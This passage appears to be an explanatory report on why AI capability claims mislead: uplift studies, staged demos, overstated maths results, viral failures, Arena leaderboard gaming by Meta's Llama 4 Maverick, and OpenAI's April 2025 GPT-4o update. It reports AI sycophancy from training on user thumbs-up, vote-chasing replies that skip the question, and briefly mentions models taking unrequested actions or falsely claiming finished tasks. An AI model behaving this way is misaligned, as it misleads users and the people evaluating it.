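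People's estimates are now much larger. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They gave lower median estimates for how much AI increased the value of their work, from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for extra tasks that wouldn't otherwise be worth doing. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest value estimates of any group.

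METR had little hard evidence to check these answers against. Seven people answered ten times or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could look at public work from two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. The respondents were also not a random sample, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

A newer design compares two models directly, so nobody has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is one pilot with one task, but it measures what someone choosing between two models would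 want to know, without relying on anyone's impression of which model was faster.

### Overestimating AI on simple tasks

Ordinary users make a mistake on very small tasks similar to the one programmers make on large projects. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants. The 24 tasks included simple arithmetic and naming an Olympic medallist, and people could do any of them alone in under five minutes.

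In one study, some participants predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did them, either alone or with a chatbot. The first group predicted 99 seconds alone and 43.3 seconds with the chatbot, a saving of 55.7 seconds. The tasks actually took 93.7 seconds alone and 86.2 seconds with the chatbot, a saving of 7.5 seconds that could easily be due to chance. The predictions were about right for people working alone, but the tasks took twice as long as predicted with the chatbot.

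On the easier half of the tasks, people took about 70 seconds with AI and 60 without it. Most of the time with AI went on steps people may not think to count. Across all the tasks, they spent an average of 48.7 seconds writing the prompt and 37.6 seconds dealing with the reply, although 41% of the prompts were copies of the instructions.

The chatbot did make the tasks feel easier, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale of mental effort, less than the 0.90 people had predicted. Someone who uses AI for a dull calculation may be happy to spend ten more seconds on it for less effort, and would be mistaken only if they thought it saved time.

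Experience with AI made people's judgement worse, at least within one session. In another study, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to do two tasks with AI or alone, then let them choose whether to use AI for two easy ones. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. The group that started with AI was also more likely to believe that it was faster. Months of use might correct this, but the developers in METR's first trial still overestimated the benefit after many hours with AI.

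Both studies asked people to compare AI with no AI. If people overestimate the benefit of two models by about the same amount, the errors might partly cancel out when they compare them. But a model that feels easier to use could also seem faster than it is, and users would discover this only by timing their work.

### The case for personal tests

A careful user could copy METR's method by flipping a coin before each task to decide which model to use, then recording how long the task took. But one person's results would be very imprecise. METR's 16 developers did about 15 tasks each, and the confidence interval for all 246 tasks together was 37 percentage points wide. With only 15 tasks, it would be roughly four times as wide, so the user might not detect even a large time saving.

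Personal tests are better at showing whether a model can do a particular job. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many benchmarks, but it also tried six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index. The index could show which models were ahead, but Epoch had to use its own tasks to find out whether any was good enough for its staff's work.

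Private prompts are also hard to train for. A company can collect public benchmark questions, or train a model to write the kind of answer that wins votes, but it can't prepare for a question it has never seen. This is why Willison keeps backup prompts secret. The protection is weaker if the user has already typed the prompt into the chatbot of a company that trains on user conversations, and it disappears once the prompt becomes famous.

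Choosing harder prompts can make up for having only a few. Suppose a bookkeeper saves tasks that her current model often gets wrong and whose answers she can check herself. If a new model succeeds on 80% of them and the old one on 20%, the old one will match or beat the new one over five independent prompts only about 3% of the time. Even a clear result applies only to work like hers, so it would be a good reason for her to switch models but a weak one for people who read about it online.

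## Staged demonstrations and viral failures in the media

Launch videos, news reports and screenshots show only the attempts that someone chose to publish. A company has good reason to publish its model's best attempts, and users on social media often share the worst, so even genuine examples may not show how a model typically performs.

### Google's Gemini video

Google launched its Gemini models in December 2023 with several videos. In the best-known one, a person draws a duck, hides a ball under a cup and plays a game with a map. Gemini seems to watch and comment aloud in real time, according to Windows Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand*. Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* reports that a post on X promoted the video as the "best way to understand" what Gemini could do.

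Google filmed a pair of hands and gave Gemini still frames from the footage with typed questions, so the model was not responding to live video. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post on Google's developer blog, includes example prompts about rock, paper, scissors. Given only the picture of the fist, Gemini described a person knocking on a wooden door. Given only the two raised fingers, it mentioned the number two. It named the game when it was given all three pictures at once, along with the question "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game."

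Identifying the game from three pictures is a real ability, but a much narrower one than viewers seemed to be watching. Someone at Google had chosen the three relevant moments and told the model that they were part of a game. A model following live video would have to pick out those moments and recognize that they were part of a game without help.

Google disclosed in the video's YouTube description that it had reduced the delays and shortened the replies, according to TechRadar's *That mind-blowing Gemini AI demo was staged, Google admits*. Google didn't mention there that no spoken conversation had taken place. Viewers could have found the real method in Chen's post, which came out on 6 December, the same day as the promotion on X, but most presumably didn't look for it.

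Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson got Google to confirm that it had used still frames and typed prompts to make the Gemini demo video. Olson wrote that this was "quite different" from what Google seemed to be suggesting (quoted in Deseret News, 2023). By 8 December other outlets were repeating the admission, including MobileSyrup in *Google staged a Gemini demo depicting a real-time conversation* (2023). Three days later Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, told a conference that the video was "completely real" because all the prompts and responses were real, Fortune (2023) reported.

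Hsiao's defence and Olson's criticism are compatible, because Gemini could have produced every reply even though the conversation never took place. To judge the model's capability, viewers also needed to know what inputs and hints it was given and how often it failed. Assembly, a manufacturing magazine, reported that Google had edited together successful responses. If so, even viewers who knew about the still frames couldn't have worked out Gemini's success rate from the video.

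### Finding a solution and solving a problem

In October 2025, OpenAI staff made a different kind of mistake with the Erdős problems, a large set of mathematical questions posed by Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them and marks many as open.

eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes how the claim grew. After a modest first post, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open" and had made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that it had found "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Sellke's phrase was about a website, and Weil's was about the state of mathematics.

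Fortune (2025) reported that Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers, unknown to Bloom, that solved the problems. The Decoder explains that "open" on Bloom's site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

Searching the literature is still a useful ability, and GPT-5 had found papers that the keeper of the list had missed. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had copied answers from the internet and passed them off as its own. By Bloom's account, that is unfair to GPT-5, which had found references that Weil then described as new solutions.

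Few readers could have spotted the mistake, since a solution looks the same to a layperson whether it is new or thirty years old. The correction could also mislead people into concluding that AI couldn't do original mathematics, but soon afterward, in May 2026, OpenAI shared an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI mentions the disproof in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, its August 2026 announcement of ten more results.

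OpenAI called those ten results "a selection". Willison (2026) noticed that it hadn't revealed how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve. On a social network for mathematicians, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that the model had attempted about 500 problems, which would make its success rate 2%. The success rate doesn't affect the quality of the proofs, but a mathematician deciding whether to try the model on her own problem would want to know it.

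### 722 manuscripts and how to check them

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). This time the company also said that it had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), so the model produced a result on about 9% of them. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026), which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted.

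Anyone can read the manuscripts, but few people can follow all of them. About 45% came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The code lets people verify a theorem without following the argument, though this still takes some work. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, explains how to do it.

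First, someone who knows Lean compares the theorem in the code with the theorem in the paper. Then they compile the code on their own machine, and Lean rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

The first step is necessary because Lean can't check whether a statement matches what the mathematician meant to prove. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right but covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would never accept a proof of it.

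Code that correctly proves less than the paper does could more easily mislead a reader. Xena counts 290 theorems in the release that came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. The code for a paper on Lech's conjecture, an open question in algebra since 1960, proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who read only that the paper "comes with Lean code" might assume a computer had checked the whole result.

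The comparison can be quick even when the proof is long. One 199-page manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the spacing of prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues point out that the theorem's statement in Lean is only nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function. An outsider has also repeated the check.

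Papers without Lean code depend on human readers to check them. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of these papers because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch, the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech and colleagues count another 14 that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

Outsiders know less about how the model got its results. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from one prompt to one AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. But OpenAI published its prompts for only ten results, and Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI maths release* that the company hadn't released the model, so nobody else could repeat the attempts.

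The manuscripts still convinced specialists. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI "has become remarkably good at proving theorems". A layperson can't check the zeta function proof, just as she couldn't have checked Weil's claim, but she can find out whether a company has published something that experts or a computer can check, and whether they have checked it.

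### From "strawberry" to Humanity's First Exam

In 2024 many people shared screenshots of chatbots miscounting the r's in "strawberry" as two instead of three. Language models receive text as chunks called tokens, not as individual letters. "Strawberry" might arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry", and the model can count the letters only if it has learned how each chunk is spelled.

The letter-counting mistake was real, and many users could reproduce it. It was weak evidence about abilities that don't require counting letters, such as explaining tax law. But someone who assumes that whatever is easy for people is easy for AI would take it as a sign of a very poor model.

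Leading models now rarely miss puzzles of this kind. One group of questions in Humanity's First Exam covers simple arithmetic, sorting, and reversing or editing strings of text. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on this group, even though each point required sixteen correct answers.

Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions about weaknesses that had gone viral, and kept a question only if at least one of five existing models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote close variants of each question and kept those that some model also got wrong. The final exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. Since some model had already failed every question, the scores don't measure how often models fail at simple questions in general.

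Even so, the top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and averaged 86% on the stricter sixteen-answer measure. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, came ninth on that measure with 73.7%. It lost about three points because it refused to answer or didn't finish its reply. The previous version, Fable 5.1, had scored 49.7%, so a screenshot of a model's mistake can go out of date within one release.

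The 86% doesn't mean that models are less reliable than people, because nobody asked a person to answer sixteen times in a row. People were right 91% of the time on a single try. If each try were independent, a person with that success rate would get all sixteen right only about a fifth of the time. A real person's mistakes wouldn't be independent, so the true figure is probably higher, but it could easily be below 86%.

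Participants working without calculators or other tools answered only 80% of the candidate questions correctly before Kelly and colleagues removed the ones that people found too hard. When four participants had to list the capital letters in a sentence, three left one out or added one, a mistake similar to miscounting the r's in "strawberry".

People and models tend to fail at different things, though. People did best on questions about pictures and worst on maths, logic and language, while models did best on maths and worst on pictures. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions chosen to be easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses in models. Models often make mistakes that the viewer would not have made, which helps explain why those mistakes look so absurd in a screenshot.

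### How selection misleads

Suppose a system succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. Over n tries,

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

P(at least one failure) = 1 − pⁿ

The table applies the first formula to a system that usually fails and the second to one that nearly always succeeds.

| Number of tries | At least one success, if the system succeeds 10% of the time | At least one failure, if the system succeeds 98% of the time |
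|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 87% |

Suppose one system succeeds at a task 10% of the time and another succeeds 98% of the time. A company that films 20 takes with the unreliable system has an 88% chance of getting at least one success to put in a video. Users who try the reliable system 100 times in total have an 87% chance of getting at least one mistake to post. Someone who sees only the video and a screenshot of the mistake will probably rank the two systems in the wrong order. If they instead saw one randomly chosen attempt by each system, they would have an 88% chance of seeing the unreliable one fail and the reliable one succeed (0.9 × 0.98).

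A success is also weaker evidence when it has been selected from many attempts. Suppose a system succeeds either 90% or 10% of the time, and a viewer wants to know which. One success on a randomly chosen try favours the higher figure by 9 to 1. If the company films 20 takes and shows a successful one whenever it has one, the better system will almost certainly produce a success to show, and the worse system has an 88% chance of doing so. The video then favours the higher figure by only 1.14 to 1. A failure selected by users is similarly weak evidence. When millions of people use a chatbot, somebody will find a silly mistake whether it is wrong 2% or 20% of the time.

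Repeated tries at the same question aren't independent. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on one try, and with four tries it answered 97.9% of the questions correctly at least once. The extra tries hardly helped because the model kept missing the same few questions. The 87% in the table is therefore roughly right for 100 different questions chosen at random, but not for 100 tries at one question.

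Viral failures are more persuasive than they should be. A sceptical user who types in the question from a screenshot may well get the same wrong answer. She has confirmed that the model fails on that question, but she still doesn't know how many others it fails on.

### Do demonstrations change what people believe?

The experiments on guessing a model's abilities provide little evidence about how people respond to staged demonstrations and viral failures. Participants saw individual answers, scores or a series of attempts rather than edited launch videos, and none of the studies set out to recruit policymakers.

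The closest evidence comes from the bidding experiment by Anthis and colleagues. For a chance at a 50-cent reward, participants bid an average of 27 cents after seeing the tool fail once in ten attempts, and 21 cents after seeing it fail five times. If the bids reflect what people believed, they expected the tool to succeed 54% and 42% of the time. These expectations differed by only 12 percentage points, although the success rates they had seen differed by 40. Participants may have had good reason to be cautious, since they had to write the new prompts themselves. But the result suggests that people may not make full use of a success rate even when they see every attempt.

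Researchers could run a fairly simple, direct test by showing one group the best of 20 takes of a demonstration and another group all 20, then asking both groups how often the system succeeds. They could repeat it with legislators and their staff, who may see demonstrations that a company has prepared for them.

### When one demonstration is enough

A single demonstration can show that something is possible. Nobody writes a correct 199-page proof by luck, so one is enough to show that a model can prove a very hard theorem. But outsiders must be able to check the result and rule out that the answer came from somewhere other than the model. In the rock, paper, scissors example, part of the answer came from the hint, and in the Erdős episode, all of it came from published papers.

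One success doesn't show how often a system succeeds, and whether this matters depends on what failures cost and how easily people can spot them. OpenAI's model had no result for about 91% of the problems it tried, yet it is extremely useful to mathematicians, who can discard the failed attempts. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost of each result at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them raises the cost per result about elevenfold, to $1,100 to $11,000, which is still very little for a problem that people have worked on for decades.

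By contrast, a patient who asks a chatbot about a medicine's dose probably can't tell which of its answers are wrong, even if 98% of them are right. A video of the chatbot getting a dose right would not help her.

One failure can also disprove a claim that something never happens. If a company promises that its chatbot will never reveal a customer's address to a stranger, one verified case proves the company wrong. A screenshot of a model miscounting the letters in a word disproves only the claim that the model never miscounts.

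## Llama 4 Maverick: a model tuned to win votes

On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it and run it themselves. But the Arena score Meta advertised came from a different version, which the public couldn't download. In a launch statement reproduced by Willison, Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, praised Maverick's low cost "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena" (Arena's name at the time). That score put the experimental version second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

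The statement was accurate but easy to misread. The score appeared between two claims about the downloadable version of Maverick, one about its cost and one that it could run on a single machine. In the fine print, Meta described the version on Arena as "optimized for conversationality", according to *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* notes that many users assumed the two versions were the same.

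### From second place to 32nd

After complaints, Arena added the downloadable version to the site. By 12 April it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). It placed below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time (Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*).

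The released version ranked thirty places below the experimental one, but models with neighbouring ranks had similar scores. In a screenshot that Willison posted on 17 April, the fifth model listed had 1392 points, 25 fewer than the experimental version. The released version, in 32nd place, must have had fewer still, so the experimental version would win at least 54% of votes between the two. The real gap was probably much larger, but even with a 150-point gap, the released version would win three in ten votes.

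Systematic tests put the released model between these two rankings. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models the group was tracking at the time. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index it scored 49, four points behind a DeepSeek model and one behind GPT-4o. Artificial Analysis had to correct the index because some answers had been marked wrong for being written as "The best answer is A" instead of in the expected format. The correction raised Maverick's score by one point and that of Scout, a smaller Llama 4 model, by seven.

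Maverick did much worse with long texts. On questions about stories of about 120,000 tokens, it got 28.1% right, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arena's voters could hardly have noticed this weakness, because the site limited prompts to 12,000 characters, or a few pages. Meta never released the experimental version, so outsiders couldn't run the same tests on it to see whether the tuning had changed anything besides its manner.

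### The replies that won

Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, with the prompts, both replies and the votes. The Decoder found that the model's replies were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', with frequent emoticons. Surge AI, which sells expert grading and so competes with Arena, gives the example of someone asking "what time is it?" The model replied with bulleted options, bold text and emojis, but didn't give the time. A chatbot without a clock could say in one line that it doesn't know.

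Style control, Arena's adjustment for length and formatting, moved the experimental version only from second place to fifth. This may be partly because it didn't adjust for emojis or tone. Arena's researchers added both in *Sentiment Control*. They had a language model sort replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and estimated how much each tone helped a reply win votes. After this further adjustment, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 fell in the ranking, and the drier Claude 3.7 rose.

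Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but the models that write cheerfully may also write better answers. This comparison can't separate the effect of tone from that of answer quality. An experiment could separate them by rewriting the same answers in different tones before people vote.

Meta's Al-Dahle blamed the mixed early results on services that were still setting up the model, and denied that Meta had trained it on test questions. Setup problems may have lowered some early benchmark scores, but they don't explain the different style of the replies on Arena, where Meta said it had submitted a special version.

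Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was more direct in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. When Patel pointed out that Maverick was by then 35th on Arena, Zuckerberg replied that it had been "relatively easy" for Meta to tune a version that could be "way at the top", and that the released model had no such tuning. He said many of these benchmarks were easy to game and called Claude 3.7 Sonnet a great model despite it not being near the top. This is a fair criticism of Arena, but Meta had advertised Maverick with its Arena score less than a month earlier. Zuckerberg said Meta would pay more attention to what users of its own products want, but their approval can also mislead a company.

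Arena promised to change its rules and said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to voters.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

At the end of April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that the experimental Maverick was one of many versions Meta had tested on Arena. Meta had tested 27 unnamed versions before the launch, plus another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had tested 10 versions between January and March. A company could see how each version scored and publish only the result it liked.

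Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a company whose models compete on Arena. They started investigating after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer contests than its rivals. To count the private versions, they collected about 5,800 contests from the site and asked the unnamed models who had made them. Models sometimes get this wrong, so the counts are approximate. Meta was also about to launch a model during those three months, and another company might have had a similar count before its own launch. But Arena didn't dispute the figure of 27 in its published reply. *The Leaderboard Illusion* later appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

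First place on the leaderboard also changed hands suspiciously fast. A Google model took the lead on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model passed it on November 20, and a different Google model took first place on November 21. Developing a new model takes much longer than a week, so Singh and colleagues infer that Google had been testing several at once.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the charge that testing unreleased models was a secret privilege. LMArena's policy on such models had been public since March 2024, and any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for. LMArena had tested nine versions for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

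Arena's reply is a good answer to the claim that it shut Cohere out, but a weaker one to the claim that companies didn't know the rules, because Arena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple versions. Singh and colleagues also found no private models from academic labs. The reply does not refute the main complaint, that companies could keep their bad scores private.

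### How much luck adds

Choosing the best of many scores raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good. Each rating is the model's true level plus some luck in the votes, and the highest of 27 ratings probably had good luck. If σ is the standard deviation of that luck, then

expected best score ≈ true level + z × σ

where z depends on the number of versions. It is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for 10, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. So a company that tests 27 equally good versions and publishes the best should expect a score about two standard deviations too high.

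To convert this into points, we need σ, the standard deviation of an Arena rating. A rating from n votes has a margin of error of about 680/√n, which is 1.96σ, so σ is about 347/√n.

| Votes per version | σ | Gain from best of 10 | Gain from best of 27 | Gain from best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 6 points | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 3 points | 5 | 7 | 8 |

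A gain of 13 points raises a model's share of the vote by less than two percentage points, but it can move the model up several places on Arena's leaderboard because the scores are so close together.

Singh and colleagues tested this on LMArena by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena objected that the margins of error overlap, so the scores aren't really different. That's true, and since the copies were identical, the whole difference must have been luck. But a company that published only the higher score would still have gained four places.

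Arena's objection to the simulations is stronger. Singh and colleagues wrote that testing 10 versions could add about 100 points. Arena replied that the gain depends on how much the versions differ, which the researchers had assumed. Elsewhere in their paper, the researchers put the gain from 20 versions at about 50 points. The first figure implies a standard deviation of 65 points between versions and the second implies 27, so neither is a reliable estimate of what happened on Arena. Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

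Both of those lower figures leave out real differences between versions, but the versions companies test usually do differ. Singh and colleagues submitted two variants of a larger Cohere model, each slightly better than the other on different benchmarks. The variants scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, and that gap is probably too large to be luck.

Suppose the true ratings of 27 versions vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each version gets 1,000 votes, which adds chance variation with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The combined standard deviation is √(20² + 11²), or about 23 points, so the best version should score about 46 points above the average one. About 35 of those points reflect a preference that would persist with more votes, and the other 11 are luck.

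Arena considers the real part a benefit, because a good benchmark should help a company find its best model. This is right if voters prefer the more capable version, but if they prefer the one with more emojis, the company has found its most popular version and might believe it is also the best at everything else.

Arena also said that gains from luck disappear as new votes come in. If it pools old and new votes, a 13-point gain from luck based on 3,000 votes falls to about 8 points after 2,000 new votes and to about 1 point after 27,000. But new votes don't remove gains from tuning. If Meta had released the experimental Maverick, the model would probably have kept most of its lead, because voters liked its style.

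### Training on Arena's data

Companies with models on Arena also receive data they can train on. Arena sends each visitor's prompt to two models, and a company that runs its own model can keep the prompts it receives. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google had received 19.2% of this data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. On their busiest days, single models from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, while the small company Reka never exceeded 3.3%. Companies that enter more private versions also receive more data. When Cohere went from one version to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

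Arena disputed an earlier claim that open models made up only 8.8% of contests and put the share at 40.9%. The figures differed mostly because the 8.8% left out models such as Llama, whose makers publish the finished model but not everything needed to rebuild it. The later version of the paper includes these models and gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Arena acknowledged that it showed the best models more often to make the site better for visitors. It corrects for this when it calculates ratings, so the extra contests shouldn't raise a model's score directly. But the companies already in the lead still get more prompts.

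Old prompts are useful because some recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Constant new visitors therefore protect Arena from memorisation less than it might seem.

To find out how much the data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, changing only how much of the training data came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o judging their answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects.

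| Share of training material from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. Someone who saw only the win rate would think the model had become far more capable.

LMArena pointed out that no people voted in this experiment, so it doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the real site. Singh and colleagues had used ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation came from models trained in the ordinary way, and it could be weaker for models trained on Arena's data. An AI judge may also reward habits that people don't.

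The claim that the gains don't carry over is based mainly on MMLU, which tests knowledge that a model mostly learns before this stage of training. A test of writing or following instructions might have shown some improvement. So the experiment is good evidence that training on Arena's data can greatly improve one score without improving another, but it doesn't show how large the effect was for Meta, Google or OpenAI.

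Singh and colleagues also complained that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, although it listed only 47 as retired. If visitors' questions change over time, a model that is no longer shown keeps a rating based on old questions, which can distort the ratings of the models it once faced. Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly and now keeps a public list of them.

### Arena's rules now

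Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, would not allow Meta to repeat exactly what it did. The leaderboard accepts only models that the public can use or that are due for release within two weeks. For an unreleased model, the company must confirm in writing that the version on Arena is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version.

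Arena still lets companies test several versions of a model under code names, withdraw them early and receive the results in private. Singh and colleagues mainly recommended publishing every score and limiting companies to perhaps three versions at a time, but Arena has done neither. Instead, if a company releases a model that it has tested privately, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. This keeps a lucky score from misleading people, provided they notice the label.

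No rule prevents a company from tuning a model to please voters and then releasing it. Such a rule would be hard to write, because companies have good reasons to make chatbots friendlier and clearer. Arena even gives companies conversations from private tests to help them improve their models. Until this year, it also let them choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the visitor's message. Companies could use these instructions to make replies longer or more cheerful without any training. Arena's April policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), mentions this option, but the current policy doesn't.

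Nobody has publicly documented a case like Maverick's in 2026. This is only mild reassurance, because the version Meta tested attracted attention when people compared it with the one they had downloaded. If a company releases the same tuned model it tested, people have no second version to compare it with. Differences between a model's results on Arena's text leaderboard and on systematic tests might raise suspicion, but they also arise without deliberate tuning.

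### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

Arena began as a research project at Berkeley and became a company in 2025. That September it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analysis of how models perform with its visitors. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that revenue had reached a rate of $100 million a year by June 2026. That rate might not last, because customers pay for what they use and have not committed to regular payments.

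Arena's valuation has risen with each funding round. The company raised $100 million in May 2025 (SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026)), another $150 million in January 2026, and $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026)). The investors named in these announcements are mostly venture capital firms, and none is a leading AI developer. So the headline repeated in Nana Bianca's *The leaderboard “you can’t game,” funded by the companies it ranks* describes Arena's customers better than its shareholders.

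Arena has a conflict of interest because it ranks companies that also pay it, which gives it a reason to keep large customers happy. Those customers also have a reason to buy any analysis that could help them climb the leaderboard. None of the evidence shows that Arena has changed a score for a customer. The dispute over private testing began before the paid service existed, and Arena could have adopted the practices that Singh and colleagues criticised to keep popular models on a free website.

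Arena answers that its business depends on being independent. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, made this case in an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026), and argued that tens of millions of votes make it hard to train a model for the test. *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资* (杨, 2026) reports that in October the company again described itself as the neutral third party that the industry needs. Arena has also published some of its data and the code that calculates its ratings.

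The argument about independence has some force, since few people would pay for a leaderboard they thought was for sale. The argument about the number of votes is weaker, because Meta didn't need to predict millions of prompts. A longer, more cheerful reply could win votes on nearly any subject.

In October Arena also added a ranking based on faults such as taking actions nobody asked for and claiming to have finished a task when the model hasn't. If the judging is sound, a cheerful tone shouldn't help a model much in this ranking. Outsiders can check part of Arena's work with the published code and data, but they can't see how many versions of a model a company tested privately or what those versions scored. Publishing those results would let anyone calculate how much luck had added to a winning score, though it might drive away some of the companies that pay for Arena's analysis.

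## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: training on users' approval

About three weeks after Meta launched Maverick, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. A small group of users had tried the update and liked it, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered people too much. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Meta had tuned a separate version of Maverick for Arena's voters, but OpenAI's update went to a product that 500 million people used every week.

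### Four days in April

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement about the withdrawal, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May 2025, explains how that happened. In one stage of training, the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

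The update did well on OpenAI's fixed tests, including maths, coding and chat. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to some users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and decided to rely on the users' reactions.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

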